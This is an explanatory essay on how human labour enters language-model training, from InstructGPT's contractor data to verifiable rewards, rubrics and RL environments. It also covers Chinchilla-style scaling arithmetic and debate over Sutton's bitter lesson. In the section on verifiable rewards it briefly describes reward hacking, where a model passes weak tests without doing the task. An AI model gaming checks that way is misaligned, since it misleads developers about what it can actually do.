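# Does scaling language models reduce or increase their dependence on human cognitive labour?

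## Where human work enters a language model, and how to measure dependence on it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models in two broad phases. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Post-training then turns the pretrained network into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Both phases use human work. Most of the pretraining text already existed, but for post-training developers pay people to write example answers, judge the model's own answers, draft marking criteria and build practice tasks.

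The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more compute (the computation spent on training), more parameters and more data, applied to general learning methods, are enough to produce most gains in AI capability. Researchers dispute it. On one interpretation, it predicts that larger models will need less paid human work, yet spending on that work has grown. To judge whether this growth means that models have become more dependent on human work, we need to know what the work does at each stage of training and what "dependence" means.

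### From web text to an assistant

InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, is still a useful example because its developers published how much human data went into it, and many later methods add to its steps or replace one of them. It started from GPT-3, a pretrained model whose largest version had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could continue a web page but was much less reliable at doing what a user asked. To change that, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

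The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are examples of how a good assistant would respond to a prompt. If the prompt asked for a two-sentence summary of a letter, for example, the contractor wrote that summary. The training set covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors. Training a model to imitate example answers is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It works much like pretraining, except that the model learns to predict the example answer, token by token.

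Next came preference rankings. The model wrote several answers to the same prompt and a contractor put them in order. Here is an invented ranked pair for the prompt "Can I freeze cooked rice?":

- Preferred: "Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it, and reheat it until it is steaming hot."
- Rejected: "Rice is a staple food in many countries and comes in thousands of varieties."

The rankings covered 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers each. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ordering four answers yields 6 comparisons and ordering nine yields 36. Ouyang and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network r that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score. For each pair in which a contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training pushes down the quantity

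−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score climbs above the other's. The gap between the two scores stands for the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first answer.

In the last step, the model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. The whole procedure, including the rankings, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It saves labour because people rank a limited number of answers and the reward model can then score as many new ones as the developer generates. The scores reflect the contractors' disagreements, however. Contractors agreed with one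 another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted the choices of others about 70% of the time.

Anthropic describes a similar process for training its current Claude models, in which human reviewers judge several responses to a prompt and further training uses prepared examples and a set of written principles.

### Answer keys, rubrics and practice workspaces

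Some answers need no human judge because a program can check them. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such checks. They trained Meta's open models with SFT and preference tuning, then added a final round that rewarded the model only when a program confirmed its answer was correct. In that round, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a test of grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, which left little room for improvement.

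For mathematics the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. For code it runs tests. An invented coding task might read: "The function `median` gives the wrong result for lists with an even number of entries. Repair it." Its tests could be two lines long:

```
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The first line passes before the repair and must go on passing; the second fails until the model has fixed the fault.

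According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), RLVR eliminates both the cost of collecting rankings and the reward model. Developers often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning or agent tasks with checkable results, as the guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes. Someone still has to write the problems and their answer keys or tests. Some of this material already exists, such as the published sets of school and competition problems that Lambert and colleagues used, but developers have to commission the rest.

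The tests also need more care than the two lines above suggest. A function that returned 2.5 for every list of four numbers would pass both. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats the switch to programmatic checks as removing a source of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. But Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI, consistently heard that reward hacking was a top concern and that a robust grader takes many rounds of revision. RLVR therefore removes one kind of human work and creates demand for another, and the balance between them has to be measured.

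Much professional work has neither an answer key nor tests. For these tasks developers use a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a second model marks the answer; the marks then serve as the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) each criterion has a title, a description and a weight, and falls into one of four categories: essential, important, optional or pitfall. An invented rubric, for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, could have three lines:

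- Essential, weight 5: states that ibuprofen together with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding.
- Important, weight 3: tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist about another painkiller.
- Pitfall, weight −2: presents a low dose of ibuprofen as safe.

Writing these criteria takes some medical knowledge, but clinicians do not always have to work on every line. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model drafts the criteria from a question and a reference answer, so people contribute the reference answer rather than the criteria. Other projects in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) use criteria that experts wrote.

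An RL environment is a simulated workspace in which a model practises. Barber and Denain define it by the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and by the surroundings that determine what those actions do. Each task consists of a prompt and a grader. The workspace may be a code repository with failing tests, a copy of a holiday-rental website, or a spreadsheet program where the model must build a pivot table. One spreadsheet environment can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one.

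Building the workspace is mostly engineering, but writing good tasks requires knowledge of the job and a sense of what current models can and cannot do. A model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. When no attempt succeeds, a second person may have to solve the task blind to show that it has a solution. One of Barber and Denain's respondents said a developer might discard a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. Developers therefore need harder tasks as the model improves.

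### Existing text, commissioned labour and staff work

Most of the human effort behind a language model went into text that people wrote for other purposes, and developers paid them almost nothing for it. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. To keep the estimate low, they assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with practically no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. Even with these low assumptions, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

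A measure that included this text would show every model to be overwhelmingly dependent on people, and would hardly help us tell whether developers need to hire more people or fewer. A narrower measure counts only commissioned human labour, which is work that developers pay people to do for training or scoring a model. Human data means the products of this labour (demonstrations, rankings, rubrics, solved problems and practice tasks).

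Public documents show this distinction only roughly. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) has separate headings for web text, partners' data, user data and synthetic data (data that a model wrote). Under "other sources", OpenAI adds that it and its vendors create data, some of it with "experienced professionals". The company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text across all categories but doesn't say how much of it was commissioned.

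Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions preference data for reinforcement learning but has no separate entry for paid work. The Claude 4 system card was more explicit, listing "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Neither company's summary gives hours, pay or headcounts. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, concluded in its assessment *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic describes its training data only at a high level.

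Researchers' own work is a third kind of human input. They design the algorithms, choose the data mixture and write the contractors' instructions. Kandpal and Raffel accordingly treat R&D salaries as a cost of training, separate from the cost of producing the text. Researchers' work can be hard to separate from commissioned labour. Barber and Denain report that developers have moved some environment-building in-house, so an employee now writes a task that a vendor would have sold. It seems sensible to classify work by its purpose and count that task as commissioned labour, whoever employs its author. A harder case appears in Anthropic's summary, which says the company may train on data from its employees' use of internal models. Those employees are paid, but the training data may be only a by-product of their jobs.

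A language model can also depend on human labour that went into another group's model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a post-training recipe that uses no new annotation. Where no program can check an answer, the recipe relies on an openly available reward model that another group trained, so the new model still learns from preference data that others gathered. Counting only the labour on each developer's own payroll would miss this dependence.

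### Five measures of dependence

A model's dependence on commissioned labour can mean at least five things: the total labour that goes into it, in hours or money; the labour needed to reach a given level at a given skill; labour's share of the cost of training; the performance the model would lose without the labour; and the expertise the workers must have.

Epoch AI defines progress in AI software as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. Labour per capability can be defined in the same way, with hours of human work in place of compute. Both measures are imperfect because benchmarks go out of date as models reach the maximum score, developers can tune a model to a benchmark, and there is no natural unit for "one skill".

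The first three measures can diverge widely. For example, suppose an earlier model needs 1,000 hours of expert work per skill and its developer teaches it 10 skills. A later model needs 200 hours per skill, but the developer teaches it 200 skills. Spending on compute rises tenfold and hourly pay stays the same.

| Invented example | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per skill | 1,000 | 200 | falls fivefold |
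| Skills taught | 10 | 200 | rises twentyfold |
| Total expert hours | 10,000 | 40,000 | rises fourfold |
| Compute spending (earlier model = 1) | 1 | 10 | rises tenfold |
| Labour cost relative to compute (earlier model = 1) | 1 | 0.4 | falls by 60% |

A company that sells expert hours would correctly report that demand had quadrupled, and a researcher who measured how much teaching each skill takes would correctly report a drop of four fifths. The total rises when the number of skills grows faster than the hours per skill shrink. Had the developer stopped at 50 skills, the total would have stayed at 10,000 hours.

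Labour's share of spending depends heavily on which compute costs are counted. Barber and Denain's respondents mostly put the price of an RL task at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, a startup that builds such tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each one, so the task costs 8% to 83% as much as that compute. The same purchase is a far smaller fraction of the developer's whole compute budget, which also includes pretraining and experiments.

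Measuring the loss from removing labour requires an experiment, or at least a comparison of models with and without it. Ouyang and colleagues made such a comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data judged much the same way. The size of the loss also depends on what the developer may use to replace the labour. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a well-chosen introductory prompt with examples, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. Two of them had each spent an hour experimenting to find that prompt, so a little staff work made up for some of the loss.

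Counting hours can easily miss changes in the expertise required. InstructGPT's contractors had to pass a screening test but did not need to belong to a profession. Data-labelling companies have since shifted from crowdsourced work towards credentialed specialists, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The same essay distinguishes data quantity (more of what a developer already has) from quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (skills absent so far). In the invented example, all the growth is in coverage and hourly pay is assumed to stay constant. If the later model had needed specialists at two and a half times the hourly rate, the wage bill would have risen tenfold, as fast as compute, and the 60% fall would have disappeared.

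## What the scaling hypothesis predicts about human labour

Writers on the scaling hypothesis usually discuss compute, parameters and data, and seldom mention the people developers pay. Readers therefore have to infer what the hypothesis predicts about commissioned labour, and its main sources suggest somewhat different answers.

### What scale replaces, according to its advocates

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed instead build in their own knowledge of the subject, which helps for the length of a project before progress levels off.

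The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go programs succeeded about 20 years later with search and self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

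The human input that proved less effective in these cases came from the researchers themselves, so it was staff work rather than commissioned labour. Sutton hardly mentions people who are paid to label examples. He even counts learning on "huge training sets" among the methods that succeeded in speech recognition, although those sets consisted of recorded human speech. He describes a broader ideal only at the end of the essay, where he wants AI agents to make discoveries themselves rather than merely contain what people have discovered.

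*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, is much more directly relevant to paid work. At the time, researchers usually pretrained a model and then fine-tuned it separately for each task, which required a labelled dataset of "thousands or tens of thousands of examples". People, by contrast, can often pick up a new language task from a few examples or a simple instruction. The paper proposed few-shot learning as a remedy, in which the user puts a handful of worked examples into the prompt and the model's parameters stay unchanged. Scaling up to 175 billion parameters greatly improved this ability, and GPT-3 came close to the best fine-tuned systems on some tasks but still performed poorly on others.

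*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, explains why a model might acquire skills just by predicting ordinary text that nobody wrote to train it. People constantly produce writing that depends on logic, causality and knowledge of the world. A model that learns to predict this writing first picks up easy regularities such as letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words tend to occur together. In Branwen's account, it can remove the remaining errors only with something like understanding, which it needs to predict, for example, whether ice cream in a freezer melts or stays frozen.

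Gwern borrows an image from the AI researcher Yann LeCun in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Paid work would then matter, but a developer would not need much of it. The essay also lists reasons for doubt, including that learning to reason from unlabelled text might take more text than exists, but Gwern thought GPT-3's results had largely answered them.

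### Strong, weak and neutral versions

These sources support at least three versions of the hypothesis, which differ in what they predict about labour. (Gwern also distinguishes a strong from a weak scaling hypothesis, but that distinction is about whether one scalable architecture is enough or researchers must invent many separate modules.)

| Version | Prediction about commissioned labour | What would count against it |
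|---|---|---|
| Strong | With enough scale, a model needs no human data made for a particular task | The benefit of adding such data does not shrink towards zero as models grow |
| Weak | A larger model needs less human data to reach a given level at a given skill | The amount needed stays level or rises with model size |
| Neutral | None | No fact about labour; only a failure of general methods to keep improving with more compute, parameters and data |

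The strong version is a natural extension of the GPT-3 paper's hopes, but it is hard to test because if today's largest model still needs human data, a defender can reply that it isn't large enough yet. For example, contractors preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, so being more than a hundred times larger did not make up for GPT-3's missing human data. This is evidence against the strong version at the scales of 2022, but a far larger model might still have closed the gap.

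A better test would train models of several sizes with and without human data for one task, and check whether the difference in performance shrinks towards zero as the models get larger. Purchases of human data are weaker evidence, since a developer may buy 500 worked examples simply because they cost less than the extra compute that would make them unnecessary.

Total spending is not evidence for or against the weak version, because it also depends on how many skills the developer wants to teach. A test has to compare the hours needed to teach the same skill to the same level. This is hard to do from public records, because developers move on to harder skills once models have mastered the easier ones. The hours spent on each new skill can therefore rise even while the hours needed for any particular skill fall.

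InstructGPT seems to support the weak version more than the strong one. Its demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts of many kinds, whereas the GPT-3 paper had described it as a problem that a single task could require that many examples. This suggests a large fall in labour per task, though the skills were not the same and the rankings required additional labour.

The neutral version follows the usual definition most literally. If scaling includes adding data, and a rubric written by a lawyer is data, then a developer who buys ten times as many rubrics is scaling up. Rising spending on labour would not count against the hypothesis. But this reading loses part of the hypothesis's original appeal, because Sutton's argument depends on the falling price of computation, and a lawyer's time does not become exponentially cheaper. If progress required paid hours in proportion to compute, it could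 stall on cost even if the neutral version were true.

### How much text an infinitely large model could save

If larger models need less human input, how much less? For pretraining text, a published formula gives a number. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They summarised the results in a formula that researchers name after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its finding that existing models were too large for the amount of text they had learned from:

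L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

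The two extra losses simply add up, so a larger model can compensate for less data, but only until the size term reaches zero. To find that limit, start with a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss available for its training compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a 1% larger model has to make do with about 1% less text. The larger size lowers the second term by α% and the smaller dataset raises the third by β%. At the best split the two changes cancel:

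α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term therefore equals β/α times the data term, and the total loss above E is

B/D^β × (1 + β/α)

Now let the number of parameters go to infinity. The size term disappears, and the loss above E is only B/D′^β, where D′ is the new amount of text. For the loss to stay the same, we need

B/D′^β = B/D^β × (1 + β/α)

and solving for the ratio of the old amount of text to the new gives

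D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less text to predict as well as the compute-optimal model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rounds this factor to 10 in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, as part of a wider argument that models learn much less efficiently than people.

Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result. That is right in the sense that the saving is always finite. Its size does not depend on A, B or the size of the original dataset, but it depends heavily on the exponents. When α and β are equal, the factor is 2^(1/β), so exponents of 0.1 would give a saving of about 1,000-fold.

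The published exponents were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, refitted the formula and obtained α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, and the paper also rounded the constants. As a result, the published formula recommended about 70 tokens of text per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, in line with the original paper's two other methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

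With the corrected exponents, the saving from infinite model size falls from 8.5-fold to 7.1-fold, which would reduce Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to about 200 billion. If either exponent is off by one standard error (0.02), the factor stays between 6.6 and 7.8. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from a different collection of web text, with the two exponents set equal, and its exponent of 0.3527 also implies a 7.1-fold saving. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-examined the original figure by another method and confirmed that the first paper had greatly understated its uncertainty, but did not overturn the main finding that parameters and text should grow together.

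The same algebra works for finite increases in size. Most of the possible saving comes early:

| Increase in parameters | Reduction in text at equal loss, published constants | Reduction in text at equal loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 100-fold | 6.0-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 7.3-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Infinite | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

Training a model ten times larger on 3.7 times less text takes about 2.7 times as much compute. Training one a thousand times larger takes about 137 times as much.

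These numbers should not be taken too literally, because they are extrapolated to an infinite model from a fit whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly outside the range to which it was fitted, with errors that grow as the gap in compute widens.

The other reason is that the calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, but developers often choose a different ratio of text to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal because small models are cheaper to run. Limited size accounts for more of the loss in such a model, so adding parameters can reduce the loss further. For a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of text for its size, the formula gives a saving of about 29-fold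 with either set of constants. Much of that saving would come from undoing the earlier decision to keep the model small.

### From tokens to paid hours

The formula supports something like the weak version for pretraining, though the benefit has an upper limit. It does not determine how much commissioned labour a new skill needs, because D counts tokens of text that mostly existed already, and L averages the errors over all of that text.

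A missing skill may hardly affect the average loss. In Gwern's example, a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" would have a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than a model that always chooses correctly, though any reader would notice the mistakes. Human readers get down to about 0.7 bits per character. The same must be true of most professional skills, which take up a tiny part of the web.

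Post-training also starts from a model that has already learned a lot, and researchers have measured a separate law for how pretraining reduces the data that fine-tuning needs. The reduction for a particular skill could be much larger than 8.5-fold if pretraining has nearly taught it, so that a few examples in the prompt are enough. There could also be almost no reduction, for example if a company reconciles its accounts by a procedure that no public text describes. Making the model larger doesn't help it learn that procedure, so someone will have to write it down or let the model practise it.

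### The supply of human text

The saving in text also applies only at equal loss, and developers want a lower loss. Earlier research had suggested that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, so each should roughly triple. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically that this follows from α and β being nearly equal. A larger model therefore needs less text to reach a given loss, but the recommended way to train it uses more text in total. As with paid labour, dependence per capability falls while total dependence rises.

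Using one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need 26.5 trillion training tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 292 trillion. Patel estimates that current frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the growth of training sets with the stock of public text written by people. It forecasts that, if the trends continue, training sets will be about as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train small models on extra text. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites a date of 2028, or 2026 in the less favourable case. These dates are extrapolations, so they estimate when developers would run out of text if they changed nothing.

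Larger models could postpone the limit, but not by much. Under compute-optimal training, the demand for text grows sevenfold when compute grows about fiftyfold. Even an infinitely large model would therefore delay the limit only by the time a developer takes to increase compute fiftyfold, and only once.

Paying people to write the missing text would cost developers about $21 billion for ten trillion words, even at Kandpal and Raffel's deliberately low rate. Commissioned labour makes more sense for material that is scarce and unusually useful, such as a solved problem or a well-designed practice task.

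Villalobos and colleagues suggest other ways forward: text written by models, transfer from fields where data is plentiful, and methods that learn more from the same amount of data. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* questions the use of model-written text, because nobody can verify its quality in open-ended subjects and it lacks the variety of human language.

### The human knowledge loophole

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post in the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that language models may be poor evidence for the bitter lesson because they need so much human writing. It separates two readings of Sutton. The "soft" reading is that methods built on human knowledge have historically lost to methods built on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all one needs. The post claims that few language researchers seriously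 hold the hard reading, and that language models do not fit even the soft one.

Sutton wrote about knowledge that researchers build into their systems, so his argument doesn't cover human knowledge that enters through the training data. In chess or Go, a program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to study, and get equally reliable information from all of them. Language models learn from text that people have written, so developers must take what exists, and its quality depends on why each person was writing. According to the post, scaling has therefore increased the dependence on handcrafted knowledge, and synthetic text doesn't remove that dependence because the model that writes it learned from the same human sources.

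The post also argues that developers continue the old habit of building in knowledge when they select training data. Researchers used to write hundreds of language patterns by hand. Now they may supply hundreds of examples of each pattern by choosing training text according to how much it improves particular benchmark scores. A less convincing example is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose problems OpenAI had privileged access to. The author does not claim to know that OpenAI trained on the problems, and notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

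The loophole seems real to me as an argument about the history of AI, but it concerns a broader kind of dependence than dependence on paid work.

If a developer could train a model on existing web text without ever hiring anyone to teach it a new task, the strong version would be correct about commissioned labour, but the model would still depend almost entirely on human writers. The objection applies to paid work mainly where the free text runs out. The post touches on this when it cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that current reinforcement learning in post-training takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did.

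Sutton doubts whether language models belong on his list. In a 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he described them as a way of using massive computation and of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He said that adding more of that knowledge improves them, which "feels good", but he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

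Sutton was more guarded in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, where he treated language models as both an example and a counterexample and said of their eventual replacement that "we just have to see" (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). In July he told an audience in Shanghai that training on human data had reached its limit and that developers had used up many of the high-quality sources (金, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, 2026). He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from experience. They reject synthetic data too, calling it "a big mistake" (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

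Sutton and the ICLR post agree that language models depend on human knowledge, but they draw opposite conclusions. The post argues that the dependence is unavoidable because human knowledge is much of what a language model is supposed to capture, so the field should credit and reward the people who contribute it. Sutton thinks the dependence is why another method will win. His evidence is mostly historical. He told the MIT audience that he could not yet show large-scale examples of his proposed design because it needs reliable continual learning, which researchers have not achieved.

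Patel replied in the interview that the two approaches can be combined. A language model trained on human text already gets some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. Most of the compute could later go into learning from experience. Sutton accepted that nothing rules this out in principle. But he said that in practice, researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it, and methods that scale better have overtaken theirs.

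Mathematics and programming are the best cases for Patel's side, because a program can check the answers and a model can learn from its own attempts, much as in Go. Sutton conceded in the interview that a model can have a real goal when it looks for a proof, but he regards mathematics as closer to computation than to learning about the empirical world. Coding also differs from Go because a person or another model still has to write each problem and tests that are hard to cheat, whereas the rules of Go generate endless positions and determine who has won.

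## Experiments on how much human data larger models need

To test the weak version directly, researchers would train models of several sizes on different amounts of human data for one skill. Hardly anyone has done this with commissioned data. Most experiments vary the model's size or the amount of data, but not both, and many use existing text or another model's judgements instead of data that people were paid to produce.

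Small datasets are often surprisingly effective in these experiments. One explanation is that they bring out skills the model acquired in pretraining but would be too small to teach it new ones. A similar uncertainty arose earlier with GPT-3. Worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on one test from 64.3% to 71.2%, and across many tests the benefit grew with model size. But *Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments did not establish whether the examples taught GPT-3 unfamiliar tasks or helped it recognise tasks from its training.

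If the explanation is right, a few examples should work almost as well as thousands, and the gains should spread to topics the examples don't cover. Training should also help little with problems the model never solves. A developer could then save a lot of labour on skills pretraining covers, but much less on other skills.

### How much data pretraining saves

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how far pretraining reduces the need for a new kind of data, in this case Python code. They trained some models on Python from scratch. Others first learned from English text, or from an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, before they trained on Python. For each pretrained model, the researchers estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to predict Python equally well.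 They called this the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted a formula to it:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the size of the Python fine-tuning set in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The exponents α and β are not the ones in the Chinchilla formula. For models pretrained on text, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For models pretrained on text and other code, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed at 0.38.

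With the fine-tuning set fixed, a model ten times larger therefore transfers 10^0.38 ≈ 2.4 times as much effective data from pretraining. For a model pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a transfer of about 140 million characters at 40 million parameters and about 340 million at 400 million parameters. The fit is only approximate, since the measured curve for the smaller model put the transfer at roughly 300 million characters, or 1,000 times the fine-tuning set.

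| Change | Effect on D_T after pretraining on text | Effect on D_T after pretraining on text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | 2.4-fold rise | 2.4-fold rise |
| Ten times as much fine-tuning data | 1.5-fold rise | 1.2-fold rise |

After pretraining on text, a tenfold larger model is thus worth about as much as a hundredfold larger fine-tuning set. The ratio is this large partly because the extra Python adds so little. The formula holds only when data is scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as less than a tenth of the Python a model needs to come within about 1% of its best possible loss. With abundant Python, pretraining left the smallest models worse than models trained from scratch.

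The pretraining text might have contained some Python, in which case fine-tuning would only have brought out what the models had already learned. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of that text. To test for hidden Python, the researchers added that much Python to the pretraining data. If hidden Python explained the result, the effective amount should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit came from material that wasn't Python. Pretraining can apparently supply part of a skill that its text hardly contains, so there is no sharp line between fine-tuning that brings out a skill and fine-tuning that teaches one.

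The experiment supports the weak version only for predicting existing text. Hernandez and colleagues did not know whether their formula would hold for supervised examples or reinforcement learning, and GPT-3 was already about a hundred times larger than the models they fitted it to. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later varied the number of pretraining steps instead of model size, and noted that few researchers had studied the subject.

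### Varying model size and examples together

The study closest to the experiment described at the start of this section comes from the AI infrastructure company Baseten. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned open Qwen3 models on tasks from the company's customers. On two of the tasks, called leasing and security, they trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples. Larger models had a lower loss throughout. Tripling the number of examples cut the loss by about 20% on leasing and about 8% on security for all three model sizes.

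Because these percentages are equal, larger models need just as much data for the same proportional improvement, but they need less to reach the same loss. Suppose a larger model's loss is 5% lower than a smaller one's after the same number of examples. If the loss keeps falling at the measured rate, the smaller model needs about 1.3 times as many examples to catch up on leasing, and about twice as many on security. As in the Python experiment, increasing model size saves the most data where additional data reduces the loss most slowly.

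The result fits the weak version but does not support the strong one, because the proportional benefit of more examples did not shrink as the models grew. But the largest model was only 3.5 times the size of the smallest, so a slow decline would have been hard to see.

O'Neill and colleagues found that replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with new examples, while keeping the total amount of training the same, lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Fine-tuning on one task also lowered the scores on all the others. A company that fine-tunes a separate model for each customer task would therefore need a new dataset for each one, although a frontier developer can train on many tasks at once.

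These results are a poor measure of human labour for two reasons. First, a model wrote the examples and revised them until they passed an automatic evaluation, so people contributed mainly the evaluation. Second, a lower loss does not always mean much better work. More examples reduced the loss most on leasing, but fine-tuning barely raised the judged score on that task because the original models were already good at it.

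### What InstructGPT's labels replaced

InstructGPT, by comparison, was trained on demonstrations and rankings that contractors were paid to produce. The contractors preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the labels made up for a 135-fold difference in size.

How well the data matched customers' requests probably mattered more than the amount of data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Even the version trained only on the 13,000 demonstrations did slightly better than both. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of what OpenAI's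 customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Several results suggest that the human labels brought out skills GPT-3 already had. More than 96% of the training data was in English, but InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could summarise code and answer questions about it. GPT-3 could do these things too, with more careful prompting. Reinforcement learning on the rankings also lowered scores on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, until the researchers mixed pretraining text back in. This drop would be odd if the labels had mainly added general ability. The labels did change behaviour that users care about. When a task required the model to stick to a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

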